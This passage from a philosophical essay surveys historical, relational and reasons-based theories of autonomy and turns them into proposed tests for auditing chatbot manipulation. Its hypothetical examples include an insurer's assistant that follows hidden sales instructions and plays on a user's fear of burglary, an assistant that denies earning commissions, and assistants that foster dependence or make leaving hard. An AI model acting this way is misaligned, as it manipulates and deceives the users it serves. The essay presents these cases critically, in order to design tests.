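Mele's own theory directly rules out certain histories. He calls a person's attitude "compelled*" (the asterisk marks his technical sense) if it meets four conditions, which Killmister sets out. An outside force instilled the attitude, bypassing her critical reflection. She can't get rid of it or weaken it. She didn't arrange the process herself, as Odysseus did when he had his crew keep him on board past the Sirens. And she has no other attitudes that would lead her to endorse it, except ones that were themselves compelled*. Beth isn't autonomous with respect to her new values because they meet all four conditions.

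Killmister objects that much of a good upbringing also meets these conditions. Adults who respect evidence can't simply stop respecting it, and they acquired this attitude before they could reason about it. They may endorse it later, but they rely on the attitude itself when they do.

For someone testing chatbots, the theory also has the opposite problem of excluding too little. A man who buys insurance on a chatbot's advice can change his mind the next day, so his decision isn't compelled*, however the chatbot got him to make it. Beth suffered what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, the radical reprogramming of most or all of a person's mental states. Chatbots are more likely to use ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips and exaggeration, and few philosophers have studied how the two are related.

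### Christman's theory

John Christman's theory is easier to turn into a test, because it relies on what the person herself would think of her history. He proposed the first version in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
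2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose a hypnotist gives someone a craving for cheesecake. If she would have resisted had she realised what was happening, the craving isn't autonomous, even if she now enjoys it.

Mele objected that people can lose control of desires they developed willingly. Weimer recounts Mele's example of Alice, an addiction researcher who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous, but can't get rid of her craving. She approved of how the craving developed, so on the 1991 theory she is still autonomous with respect to it.

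Christman (1993) raised a further problem himself in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, his reply to Mele. He might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods his old teacher used. A person's attitude to a process can differ from their attitude to its result, and the 1991 theory concerns the process.

In his later theory, a person's autonomy depends on whether she would accept the result of the process that shaped her, knowing what that process was. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she had forgotten. If this discovery would make her disown her revolutionary values, she isn't autonomous with respect to them. Someone who thinks his upbringing was too strict may still accept the character it gave him, in which case the upbringing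 doesn't count against his autonomy.

The change affects how we judge the case of the smoker whose chatbot shamed him into quitting. He would have resisted the shaming, so his desire to quit fails the 1991 conditions. But if he resents the method and is still glad to have quit, his desire meets the conditions of the later theory.

Christman gave his fullest statement in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). Quante quotes the five conditions, which concern a person's "basic organizing values and commitments". In plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to such a value if:

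1. She is able to form effective intentions to act on it, which takes social, bodily, emotional and cognitive skills.
2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on her other basic motives.
3. She could be imagined reflecting on it at length, in a variety of conditions, with an adequate description of how she came to hold it.
4. After this reflection she would not be alienated from it, which means that she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
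5. Nothing would distort the reflection.

The two conditions on competence are the least relevant to a chatbot's influence, since most users are competent before and after a conversation. The condition on distortion is meant to prevent a regress. If any influence on someone's reflection could undermine it, she would have to reflect on her reflection, and so on. Christman instead excludes factors that effectively settle the outcome in advance, such as drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation, and an education that leaves little opportunity to raise questions. Killmister objects that he also mentions manipulation as a distorting factor without explaining what it is. A tester would have to use only Christman's concrete examples to avoid the circularity in Dworkin's theory.

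### How much alienation is too much?

Christman replaced identification with non-alienation because he thought the requirement to identify with a value was either too weak or too demanding. Everyone has inner conflicts, he says, and an "ironic acceptance" of them may be healthy. Alienation is more serious because an alienated person feels constrained by a trait as if by an outside force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects.

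Quante thinks this moves the problem without solving it. If every kind of alienation undermines autonomy, Christman's condition is as demanding as the one it replaced. If only deep alienation does, the condition is too weak, because Christman describes the deeply alienated person as unable to present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others. Most cases fall in between. Quante points out that people may endorse a trait wholeheartedly or with reservations, reject it mildly or so violently that they can hardly function, consider it unimportant, or suspend judgment.

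He also asks whose standards apply when the reflection is only hypothetical. The influence may have shaped the person's own standards, but a verdict based on general standards of what is reasonable may have little to do with that person.

Quante's most radical objection is that a person can exercise autonomy by rejecting one of her own traits. Someone who examines her ambition and dislikes it is evaluating herself, and Quante thinks this capacity is what matters. Deep alienation is incompatible with autonomy because it disrupts her ability to act, not because her judgment is negative.

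Quante therefore proposes that we stop looking for a complete list of positive conditions and count people as autonomous by default, until someone has a good enough reason to challenge this in a particular case. He accepts that nobody can list every challenge in advance, and thinks that the practice of treating one another as autonomous ultimately depends on trust. Mele's recent work on moral responsibility is similar in one respect, since he requires only that a person lack certain kinds of history. This is partly because he can't rule out a being who comes into existence fully formed and is responsible for her first action.

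Because Quante presumes autonomy by default, a tester doesn't need to establish a respectable origin for each of a user's beliefs. The tester could instead investigate specific challenges to that presumption, such as an undisclosed commission or a hidden instruction. But users have no reason to complain about well-hidden influences, so a regulator that waited for complaints would miss the worst cases. It would need to audit some systems at random. Presuming that the user is autonomous also doesn't entitle the company to a presumption that its methods are acceptable.

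### The history test

The history test asks whether a person would reject a new belief or choice if they learned how it came about. Suppose a man asks his insurer's assistant whether his policy needs renewing. The insurer has instructed the assistant to sell extra theft cover. The man mentioned in an earlier chat that his neighbour had been burgled, and the assistant brings this up twice. He buys the cover.

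The tester would tell him about the instruction, the stored message and how the assistant used it. After giving him time to think, she would ask whether he still wants the cover and let him cancel it without a penalty. She would ask separately how he feels about the assistant's methods, since he might resent them and still want the cover. Quante's range of responses would make a better answer scale than yes or no. An insurance policy is unlikely to destroy anyone's sense of who they are, so the threshold for failing the test should be well below deep alienation.

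Christman's condition is hypothetical, and in 1993 he admitted that hypothetical tests are "notoriously problematic" because accidental factors can affect what a person would have done. Actually telling people how they came to hold a view avoids some of the guesswork, but accidents such as a bad mood can still affect their answers, which is a reason to ask again on another day.

The test requires records that users, and most outside researchers, don't have:

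- the system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users normally can't see
- the full log of the conversation, including any documents or advertisements that the system retrieved
- the profile data that the system had stored or inferred about the user, and which of it the model received during the conversation
- commissions and other payments that depended on the user's choice
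- the exact version of the model, and what its developer or operator rewarded when training or adjusting it
- the user's beliefs and plans before the conversation.

None of these records will show that the assistant "chose" to play on the man's fear. But the tester can delete the message about the burglary from his profile and rerun the conversation many times. If the assistant then hardly ever mentions burglary, she can tell him that his message made the difference, without having to say what the assistant intended.

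The record of earlier beliefs matters because people often don't notice an influence. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply a historical view of authenticity to AI systems that support decisions. They argue that a person must at least be able to become aware of a change in her values, or she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. Participants tended to adopt the model's position in their posts and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with what they already thought, and only 30% when it didn't. Asking these people whether the model had manipulated them would reveal little unless a tester first showed them that their opinions had moved.

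According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Alan Strudler has proposed a related way of identifying manipulation. He thinks someone is manipulated if a chain of events changes their behaviour as desired only because they are unaware of it. A surprise party meets that description, since the guest of honour would behave differently if she knew why her friends wanted her at the restaurant. But she passes the history test if she learns the truth and is glad she came.

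### Whose description?

Christman requires an adequate description of the history, but any conversation has many true descriptions. The insurer could tell the man that its assistant used his earlier messages to suggest suitable cover. A critic could tell him that the assistant used his neighbour's misfortune to frighten him into spending money. An engineer could tell him that a neural network produced a sequence of likely words, which is true but would not help him.

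A reasonable rule is to include whatever affected the outcome and leave out words that already express a verdict, such as "exploited" or "helpful". The man should learn that the insurer told the assistant to sell the cover, that the assistant mentioned the burglary because of his earlier message, and, if tests show it, that customers buy more often when the assistant does this. He should also learn about any good evidence the assistant gave him, because leaving it out would make his decision look worse than it was.

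A tester still has to judge how far back to go and which differences are large enough to mention. She can show drafts to both the insurer and its critics. She can also vary the wording, as in the endorsement test, and withhold a verdict if the answers change with it.

### Harmless origins that people dislike

People sometimes reject good ideas because of where they came from. Suppose a sound argument persuades a voter to support a new tram line, but he drops his support when he learns that a party he dislikes used an AI system to write the argument. The argument is still sound. If his reaction counts as repudiation, the test would classify an honest message as manipulative.

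Christman's piano example provides part of a reply, because a person can dislike a source and keep what he got from it. The tester should ask the voter about the tram line and the party separately. But this won't help if he turns against the tram line because he dislikes the party. The tester then needs to know how people react to the history of an honest message from the same source, so she can subtract the effect of dislike alone.

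A belief's origin can also be relevant to whether it is justified. If the party's system left out the cost of the tram line, learning this gives the voter a good reason to reconsider. To distinguish this reaction from prejudice, the tester would have to ask whether the facts about the belief's origin bear on it, so she would have to rely partly on a theory of reasons.

The opposite problem is that some people won't mind a method that others find outrageous. In a note to his 1991 paper, Christman says that for any process supposed to subvert autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. He concludes that she shouldn't count as lacking autonomy. A test that follows him respects people's own values, as it should, but its results depend on what people have come to expect. If users get used to assistants that play on their fears, fewer will repudiate the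 views they form that way, and the same assistants will do better on the test.

### When disclosure does the persuading

Solemnly telling people that a chatbot had hidden instructions may suggest to them that they ought to feel manipulated. Any experiment that reveals a chatbot's tactics to its users has this problem. Reflection can also weaken a sound commitment. Christman imagines someone telling her partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship. The announcement may damage the relationship even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever.

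Disclosure can also fail to change people's minds when it should. Christman cites research on cognitive dissonance suggesting that people accept information that fits their self-image and resist information that threatens it, whatever the evidence. A man who prides himself on being hard to fool may insist that he had wanted theft cover all along.

A comparison group deals with some of this. Researchers could randomly assign customers to the insurer's assistant or to an honest one, and then randomly decide who learns how their assistant worked. Suppose that a week later, 50% of the people who used the insurer's assistant and learned nothing have the cover, compared with 30% of those who learned how it worked. For the honest assistant, suppose the figures are 35% and 31%. Disclosure reduced purchases by 20 percentage points for the insurer's assistant and 4 for the honest one. The 16-point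 difference is the best estimate of how much people were reacting to the insurer's methods, provided that both disclosures had the same length and tone. This group estimate doesn't identify which customers would have repudiated their purchases.

### A judge the influence has already changed

Weimer's objection to Christman's later theory is that Beth might thank the Dean if he told her what he had done. She now thinks philosophy matters more than anything else, so she may well be glad that he made her lose interest in her hobbies. Her present attitudes determine how she would react to her history, so a test based on her reaction has the same difficulty as theories that ignore history altogether.

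Christman was aware of this danger. In his 1991 paper, he criticises a similar proposal by Robert Young, arguing that conditioning could be strong enough to make people identify with a desire even after they learn where it came from. He also argues that requiring desires to cohere over a whole life doesn't help, since someone could manipulate a whole life coherently. He responded by excluding reflection under distorting influences, but it is unclear whether this covers Beth, who can concentrate, consider alternatives and ask questions as well as Ann can.

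Killmister defends Christman in less extreme cases. She discusses Meredith, a young woman who decides to get breast implants after her older partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. Critics say that Meredith may have absorbed sexist norms so thoroughly that she approves of how she acquired them. Killmister replies that Meredith has other beliefs and values she can use to assess the norms. If she reconciles the norms with the rest of her outlook, they have plausibly become her own. If all of someone's values came from indoctrination, the critics would have to suppose that a true self was hidden underneath, which most of them don't believe. Killmister still thinks that autonomy requires more than Christman's conditions.

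Her reply works well for a single conversation about insurance, which leaves nearly all of the man's values as they were. It is less convincing for someone who has confided in the same chatbot every day for two years. Testers could ask users which methods of influence they would accept before they start, and later compare their answers with what happened. Beth would surely have refused the operation if the Dean had asked her beforehand, and her gratitude afterwards doesn't cancel that refusal. Asking beforehand won't help with a child who starts using an AI tutor at six, before she has settled views about how anyone should shape her values.

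### From basic values to single beliefs

The 2009 conditions concern the values people organise their lives around, while most AI persuasion concerns narrower matters, such as whether a supplement works or a tax is fair. A person can decide about theft cover without an "acceptable autobiographical narrative". In 1991 Christman left open whether his theory applied to beliefs. In 1993 he called his focus on desires too inflexible and hoped to extend the theory to values, character traits and many other psychological states.

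The history test can use his central idea without his description of alienation. A person repudiates a belief when they give it up, or become much less confident in it, because of how they acquired it. If the man learns that the assistant exaggerated the burglary rate, he may stop believing that his street is dangerous without feeling estranged from any part of himself. He may also look up the police figures, find that his street is dangerous, and keep the belief on new grounds. The tester should therefore record his answer both before and after he looks for more evidence. Otherwise, she will credit the assistant with a belief that he has since justified for himself.

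Some narrow beliefs also involve a person's basic values. A chatbot might persuade a woman to support a tax that interests her only slightly, though she is committed to making up her own mind about politics. If she learns that the chatbot hid the best arguments against the tax, she could reject her new opinion because she formed it in a way she doesn't accept, even before she knows whether it is correct.

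Small changes can also add up. Buijsman and colleagues argue that repeated use of an AI system may gradually change people's values within an area such as politics or medical diagnosis, and that the changes may persist after they stop using it. They cite a study by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system. After the researchers removed the system, these people still made more errors than an unassisted group. Someone shown the history of any one of these judgments might dismiss it as a minor mistake. To learn whether she would repudiate the overall change, a tester would have to show her how her judgments had shifted over months of use.

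## Relational accounts: what standing a person has with others

Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife wears the clothes her husband prefers, entertains the guests he chooses and moves to a new city for his career. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She seems entirely content, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, many feminist philosophers resist the conclusion that she governs her own life.

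A deferential wife might pass both the endorsement test and the history test. Susan Babbitt argues that the wife would still choose deference even if she had full information and reasoned well, because being inferior to men is part of her identity. Learning how she came to be this way might not change her mind either. Paul Benson raised this problem for Christman's theory with the example of a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her appearance. Benson thinks beauty norms are so deeply ingrained in her that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had noticed herself acquiring them.

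According to relational theories, whether people govern their own lives depends partly on their standing with others. Feminist philosophers developed these theories because they distrusted an older ideal of autonomy, the self-made man who needs nobody.

### Causes and constituents

Relational theories come in two forms. According to the causal form, relationships build or damage a person's capacity for autonomy. People learn from parents, teachers and friends how to make their own decisions, and a bad upbringing can stunt that ability. Diana Meyers distinguishes deciding well in particular situations from deciding the big questions, such as whether to have children or pursue a career. A girl whose family values only marriage and motherhood may learn to handle particular situations well but decide the big questions badly, because she never considers the alternatives. Someone who thinks that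 autonomy consists entirely in reflection can accept the causal form.

The constitutive form is more controversial. It holds that some relationships or social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so a person who lacks them lacks some autonomy whatever is going on in her mind. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) illustrates this with an example from Marina Oshana. Two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but one lives in a society that gives her no way out. On a constitutive theory, the woman who could leave can count as more autonomous, even though their minds are alike.

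The two forms call for different measurements. If relationships matter only as causes of autonomy, a tester has to follow a chatbot's users for months to find out whether they have become worse at deciding for themselves. If relationships are part of autonomy, she can inspect on the first day the terms on which people use the chatbot, and those terms may fail the test before anyone's judgment has suffered.

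### Oshana on control

Oshana holds that autonomous people have actual power and authority over the choices that shape their lives. Her best-known example is a woman living under the Taliban who is not allowed to support herself, has no say in her daughters' schooling, and needs permission and a male relative with her to travel. Oshana denies that the woman is autonomous, even if she endorses all of this, because her way of life continues only at the will of other people.

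Oshana holds that autonomy depends on a person's situation, whatever he or she wants. A newly released prisoner may wish he were back in prison, but if he is mentally competent he is now autonomous, since nobody else controls his life. Her theory also concerns a person's life as a whole, so someone living in slavery could lack autonomy in this sense and still make some choices autonomously.

A theory that considers only attitudes has trouble distinguishing a feudal serf with a kind lord from a free farmer, because the two may want and believe the same things. A survey of the serf's opinions would not reveal that his lord can evict him tomorrow. Similarly, someone who has entrusted all her savings and correspondence to one company's AI assistant might report that she is happy with it.

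### Benson on losing trust in oneself

Benson (1994) describes a passionate and imaginative woman who is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a doctor whom she trusts, decides she is psychologically unstable and treats her as if she were mad. She becomes helpless and disoriented, and loses her sense of her own worth. She still reasons as well as before, but Benson thinks she has lost autonomy because she no longer considers herself competent to answer for what she does.

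Her case is difficult for both of the earlier tests. The medical establishment shares her husband's opinion, so if a tester gave her all the publicly available information, as Tarsney proposes, she would find the same diagnosis of hysteria in the textbooks. She also wouldn't object to how she came to doubt herself, because she believes she had good scientific grounds. But a tester who had measured her confidence before the diagnosis and again two years later would at least find a drop that needed explaining.

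Trudy Govier and Carolyn McLeod also argue that autonomy requires self-trust. McLeod describes Anna, who has a miscarriage at six weeks and feels unable to put her grief into words, partly because people don't think there is much to grieve about and tell women in her position that it could have been worse. Such remarks are usually well meant, so people can damage someone's self-trust without intending to. McLeod adds that self-trust has to be justified, so overestimating one's competence doesn't help. *A Relational Account of Intellectual Autonomy* (2019) makes the related claim that thinking for oneself requires a sense of being an equal member of the community of people who inquire and know things.

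### Westlund on answering for oneself

Andrea Westlund thinks autonomous people hold themselves answerable to others for the commitments they act on. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is willing to respond to critics, though their arguments don't convince her, and the other isn't. Westlund regards only the first as autonomous. Oshana would consider neither woman autonomous if they live as the Taliban woman does. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* examines this conflict.

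Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, explains that deference undermines autonomy only if it goes deep enough. A deeply deferential wife treats every challenge to her way of life as a question for her husband to answer. She may be able to construct an argument, but she doesn't feel she owes anyone an answer. A wife whose deference is shallower can say why she defers, and her reasons don't have to persuade anyone. Westlund also requires some humility about whether one's commitments are defensible, so on her account both too much and too little confidence can undermine autonomy.

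Christman questioned whether this is really a relational theory. If the purpose of answering critics is to check that we have good reasons for our values, he wrote in 2011, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions. Westlund replies that an autonomous person not only can sift reasons but also expects herself to respond to legitimate demands from other people, and that this expectation is a relation to them. Christman's machine is now easy to build. A chatbot might well give its users practice in answering objections if it raised good ones, but not if it agreed with everything they said.

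Natalie Stoljar worries instead that someone whom nobody challenges never has to answer for anything, and without education or open debate may not learn how. Westlund accepts that a person can be answerable without ever facing a challenge, and points out that most of us hold some values that no one has questioned. A tester who wants to know whether users are answerable will have to challenge them herself.

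### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Catriona Mackenzie suggests that these philosophers are describing different dimensions of autonomy:

- Self-determination means having the opportunities one needs to make important decisions and carry them out. This is Oshana's subject.
- Self-governance means having the skills to make those decisions. Meyers and most theorists of reflection concentrate on this.
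- Self-authorization means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life and speak for oneself, which is what the doctor's wife has lost. Westlund's theory also belongs here.

A person can have one of these dimensions of autonomy without the others. A woman whose husband controls the bank account may reason well and know her own mind, but she can't act on much of what she decides. The doctor's wife might have plenty of money and every legal right but still lack self-authorization. Mackenzie also argues that people can sustain self-authorization only if others recognize their authority, which would explain why one respected doctor could do so much harm.

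The scheme makes it less urgent to decide which theory is correct, because a tester can check all three dimensions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the scheme leaves open whether any dimension is necessary or sufficient for autonomy, so it doesn't determine the verdict when the dimensions conflict.

### The paternalism objection

Suppose a soldier commits herself to a code of honour that demands unconditional obedience, and still affirms it after long reflection on her life. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons*, Christman thinks a theory that declares her non-autonomous is perfectionist, meaning that it builds in a view about which ways of life are good. Christman makes the same charge against Oshana, whose account he thinks is implicitly committed to an ideal of social equality that reasonable people may reject.

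Uma Narayan gives the real example of the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in seclusion at home and veil in public. They say openly that this limits their education and mobility and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty and social standing that they believe it gives them. Khader points out that they also have a financial interest in veiling and seclusion, because they depend on income from a shrine that attracts visitors partly through the women's visible purity. An outsider who closed the shrine to liberate them would make them poorer.

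Khader's main argument is that respect for autonomy is the usual reason for not forcing people to do things for their own good, so if oppressed people lack autonomy simply because others oppress them, they lose this protection while their oppressors keep it. In *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism*, Christman (2014) points out that a paternalist's own actions can affect whether someone is autonomous. The doctor's wife illustrates this, since her husband's belief that she can't look after herself helps to make it true.

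Oshana accepts part of this, since she thinks strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes necessary to preserve a competent person's autonomy. Other defenders of constitutive theories have tried to avoid that conclusion. Stoljar says oppressed people need the freedom to act otherwise, so reformers should give them more options without making anyone take up the new ones. Khader answers that some options are best secured by force. Clare Chambers, for example, has argued that banning breast implants may be the best way to free women from the expectation that they have large breasts.

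Mackenzie replies that rationality entitles people to freedom from coercion, and oppressed people are as rational as anyone else. James Rocha likewise bases respect on the capacity for autonomy, which oppression leaves intact. Khader considers replies like Mackenzie's ad hoc. She asks why we should describe opportunities as part of autonomy if autonomy no longer protects people's choices and we already have the word "opportunities".

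However, an argument in Laitinen and Sahlgren's *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (2021) independently supports Rocha's position. They consider people whose discriminatory upbringing has kept them from becoming autonomous. If only people who are actually autonomous had a right to respect for their autonomy, these people would have no complaint. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that the right must rest on people's capacities and potential, even when others have hindered them. This gives constitutive theorists a principled reason to say that someone lacks autonomy but that this doesn't entitle others to push her around.

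Westlund avoids the objection more directly because her theory is content-neutral: it doesn't rule out any values or way of life. Khader exempts it from her criticism. But the eighteen-year-old student can probably defend her beauty routine articulately, so she will often count as autonomous on Westlund's theory. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, also doubts that the theory is completely neutral, since people who hold themselves answerable are applying a standard to themselves. His own requirement, that people consider themselves competent and worthy to answer, includes a modest value judgment, but he says it leaves plenty of room for non-liberal views of self-worth. The dispute about Oshana's stronger theory continues, most recently in Humphries (2025), *Defending Relational Autonomy*.

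For a test of AI systems, the objection has less force than it has in politics, because the verdict concerns a product. A tester who finds that a company makes its assistant too hard to leave hasn't said that the customers are incapable of running their lives. But Khader warns that reformers tend to overlook what people lose when someone takes away a practice they care about, and the same would apply to a regulator that responded to the finding by banning an assistant many people like. Those users would lose much less if the regulator required the company to make leaving easier.

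### Vulnerable people and vulnerable situations

Recent writers on AI have drawn on both forms of the theory. In Laitinen and Sahlgren's model, respect from others and self-respect are parts of autonomy, while money, laws, culture and information are preconditions for it. They deny that AI systems can literally respect anyone, because the systems are not moral agents. In their view, there are still norms for how AI systems ought to be, and the people who design and use the systems have a duty to make them that way. A test built on this model can examine how a chatbot treats its users without establishing whether it has any attitude toward them.

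Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, apply relational ideas to chatbots that talk as though they care about the user. They describe two ways such a chatbot can take over someone's decisions. In what they call stealth influence, the chatbot presses for one option under the guise of care, perhaps by presenting it as the kind thing to do. In substitution, the user gradually stops working out her own reasons, stops tolerating indecision and stops consulting people who might disagree.

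Both can look like consent, since a user who has handed over her judgment may be happy to have done so. Xu and colleagues therefore do not treat agreement as evidence of autonomy. They would consider whether the user had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed. They also think chatbots should not claim exclusive intimacy with users or penalise them for disengaging.

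Xu and colleagues' framework addresses the worry about paternalism. Companies often protect users by restricting what certain groups can do, such as minors or people with a psychiatric diagnosis. Xu and colleagues object that this stigmatises people and misses anyone outside those groups. A confident forty-year-old, for example, may be easy to influence in the month after a divorce. They propose that a chatbot respond to vulnerable situations and stop treating a user as vulnerable once the situation ends. Belonging to a group would still raise the starting level of protection, and they consider this higher level indispensable for children, but the chatbot's response would also depend on the user's situation.

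### The relationship test

The relationship test is whether a person can question, refuse and leave the source of influence, and whether they still trust their own judgment. Suppose a self-employed gardener uses his bank's AI assistant for six months. It tells him how much to save, when to replace his van and which of the bank's loans to take.

To find out whether the gardener can question the assistant, the tester can write sound and unsound objections to its advice and run them thousands of times. The assistant should explain its advice, but change it only when the objection is sound. If it gives in to every objection, the gardener can't learn from its answer whether he was right, so he is hardly better off than with an assistant that ignores him. The tester should also include questions about the bank's interests. The chatbot that sold the sleepless woman her supplements would fail if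 it denied earning a commission when she asked.

Refusal is easy to observe. The tester can count how often the assistant brings up a loan after the gardener has declined it, and check whether its later advice gets worse. To test how easily he can leave, she can record how long it takes to close the account, what it costs, and whether he can take his records with him. She could also ask randomly selected customers to do without the assistant for two weeks and report what they missed. But difficulty leaving isn't always a bad sign, because anyone who leaves an excellent accountant loses something. The tester has to separate the loss of a useful service from obstacles the bank has added, such as withholding his records or making him feel guilty.

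She can then ask how often he discusses money with his wife, with an accountant or with a rival service, and compare this with his habits before he had the assistant. She can make the same comparison over time for similar customers who never had it. She can also check the transcripts to see whether the assistant encouraged him to get other opinions or talked him out of it.

Self-trust needs more care, because McLeod is right that it can be misplaced. A simple method is to give the gardener 20 budgeting questions to answer without help and ask him to predict his score. Suppose he predicts 14 at the start and gets 13. Three different results are possible after six months:

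- He predicts 8 and gets 13. He has lost confidence but no skill, like the doctor's wife.
- He predicts 8 and gets 8. His opinion of himself is accurate, but he has become worse at budgeting.
- He predicts 13 and gets 13. His slight overconfidence has gone, and the assistant may have done him some good.

A questionnaire measuring only his confidence would produce the same result in the first two cases, although they need different remedies. The tester would again need a comparison group, since a bad year for gardeners could also lower his confidence.

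Finally, following Westlund, she can challenge him, for example by raising an objection to his new loan that the assistant never mentioned. He passes if he answers it, or admits that he hadn't considered it and wants to think about it. If he says only that the assistant recommended the loan, she can ask why he relies on it. If he answers that its forecasts were right all summer, he has given a reason of his own. If he has no reason and doesn't see why he should need one, his deference is deep.

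| Indicator | What to measure | Time needed | What the tester must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | Replies to scripted objections | Days | Which objections are sound |
| Refusing | Repeated offers and worse treatment after a refusal | Days to weeks | How much persistence is acceptable |
| Leaving | Time, money and records lost; effects of a two-week break | Weeks | Which losses are unfair obstacles |
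| Other sources | Consultation before and after, against a comparison group | Months | How much outside advice is enough |
| Self-trust | Predicted and actual scores without help | Months, with a baseline | Which skills people need to keep |

The measurements that take days need no human participants, so a developer could repeat them for every new version of a model. When measurements take months, the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive. But only the measurements that take months can reveal substitution, which happens through many small acts of delegation.

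The test identifies relationships in which people would find it hard to notice or escape manipulation, but a tester needs other evidence to show that manipulation took place. A website that anyone can question and leave would score well, yet it may still contain one very effective lie. If a town's only benefits office gave advice through an assistant that claimants couldn't avoid, the assistant would fail the part of the test about leaving, even if its advice were impeccable and it manipulated no one.

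Several judgments in the table depend on values as well as facts. Hardly anyone minds that calculators have made people worse at long division, but many would mind if the gardener could no longer tell a good loan from a bad one. People also disagree about how much advice a sensible person seeks. A tester who expects everyone to consult widely may be imposing her own idea of a good life, as Christman suspects Oshana of doing.

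Lee (2022) proposes using Westlund's theory when a person's own sense of being autonomous conflicts with an outsider's verdict. Here, the tester would put her findings to the gardener and take his reply seriously. If she tells him that he no longer discusses money with his brother, he may say that those conversations always ended in a row and he is glad to be rid of them. That is a good reason to disregard the drop in consultation. But if he asks the assistant what he should say to her, that request is better evidence about his autonomy than the answer he gives.

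## Reasons accounts: whether an influence engages good reasons

The endorsement, history and relationship tests all come from theories of autonomy, so they assume that manipulation matters because of its effect on a person's autonomy. Some philosophers doubt this. Others think testers can recognise manipulation more directly by asking whether the influence itself gave the person good reasons. On this approach, a tester can object to a guilt trip because undeserved guilt is a poor guide to what to do, without first finding out whether the person would endorse the result.

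### Buss's challenge

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, manipulators don't take away their targets' choices and usually rely on them to choose, so the targets remain autonomous. Second, an autonomous person would have no good reason to reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Buss's main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through manipulation.

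Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, restate the first part as an argument about deception. People act autonomously if they make the choice they see as justified in the circumstances. Deception doesn't stop them from doing that, so the wrong in deception isn't a loss of autonomy. Like Buss, they discuss Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, in which Johannes lies to Cordelia about his love and their future, wins her, and abandons her. Cordelia thinks she committed herself freely, and her choice was justified given what she believed.

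Martin and Strudler reply that the deeper the factual error behind a choice, the less autonomous the choice is, unless the error is the person's own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. They imagine scientists who secretly put a man's brain in a vat and feed it the experience of ordinary life. He "chooses" pancakes every morning and his beliefs fit together perfectly, but there are no pancakes and he has no mouth. Smaller mistakes may not reduce autonomy. Columbus sailed for India on a false belief, but he knew he was taking a gamble. Someone who ignored the evidence and trusted an astrologer would be at fault for the error. Cordelia's error was deep and it wasn't her fault. She had also trusted Johannes enough to accept what he said without question, which gave him control over her decision.

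This reply works well for deception. Buss's premise comes close to equating autonomy with rational agency, but the partner who cleans the house for a visit that will never happen shows that someone can act rationally without acting autonomously. The reply is less useful for nagging and emotional blackmail, whose targets may have no false beliefs. In those cases, a defender of autonomy has to say that pressure short of coercion can also reduce autonomy. The defender can answer the point about romance by denying that the manipulation people welcome is wrongful.

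The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a harder case. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, so Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to have supported her autonomy, yet helping her honestly would have been better. One can say that he undermined her autonomy for a moment and protected it in the long run. But the momentary damage shows only in Irving's method, since the outcome is the one Tonya chose for herself.

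In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) make a narrower criticism. They think Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as undermining autonomy by definition. In their view, manipulation often undermines autonomy, but whether it does has to be checked. Their example is an app called Breakthrough, which frees its users from social convention by reminding them of their goals and prompting them to reconsider their motives. Cordula, who uses the app, drops several old friends who now seem merely conventional and trains for a triathlon. She responds well to reasons and endorses her new life, but Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her.

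The example is weak because Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, and Klenk and Hancock describe nothing that the app hides from Cordula. Susser and colleagues could therefore deny that the app manipulates her. Klenk and Hancock also have a better argument. Whenever someone endorses an action, we can ask how she came to endorse it, then how she came to accept her grounds for endorsing it, and so on. Manipulation could have entered at any step, and a theory that required every step to be free of it would count hardly anyone as autonomous. They also soundly conclude that evidence that a system manipulates people is not yet evidence that those people have become less autonomous, and that researchers should measure the loss of autonomy separately.

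### Gorin and Renzo

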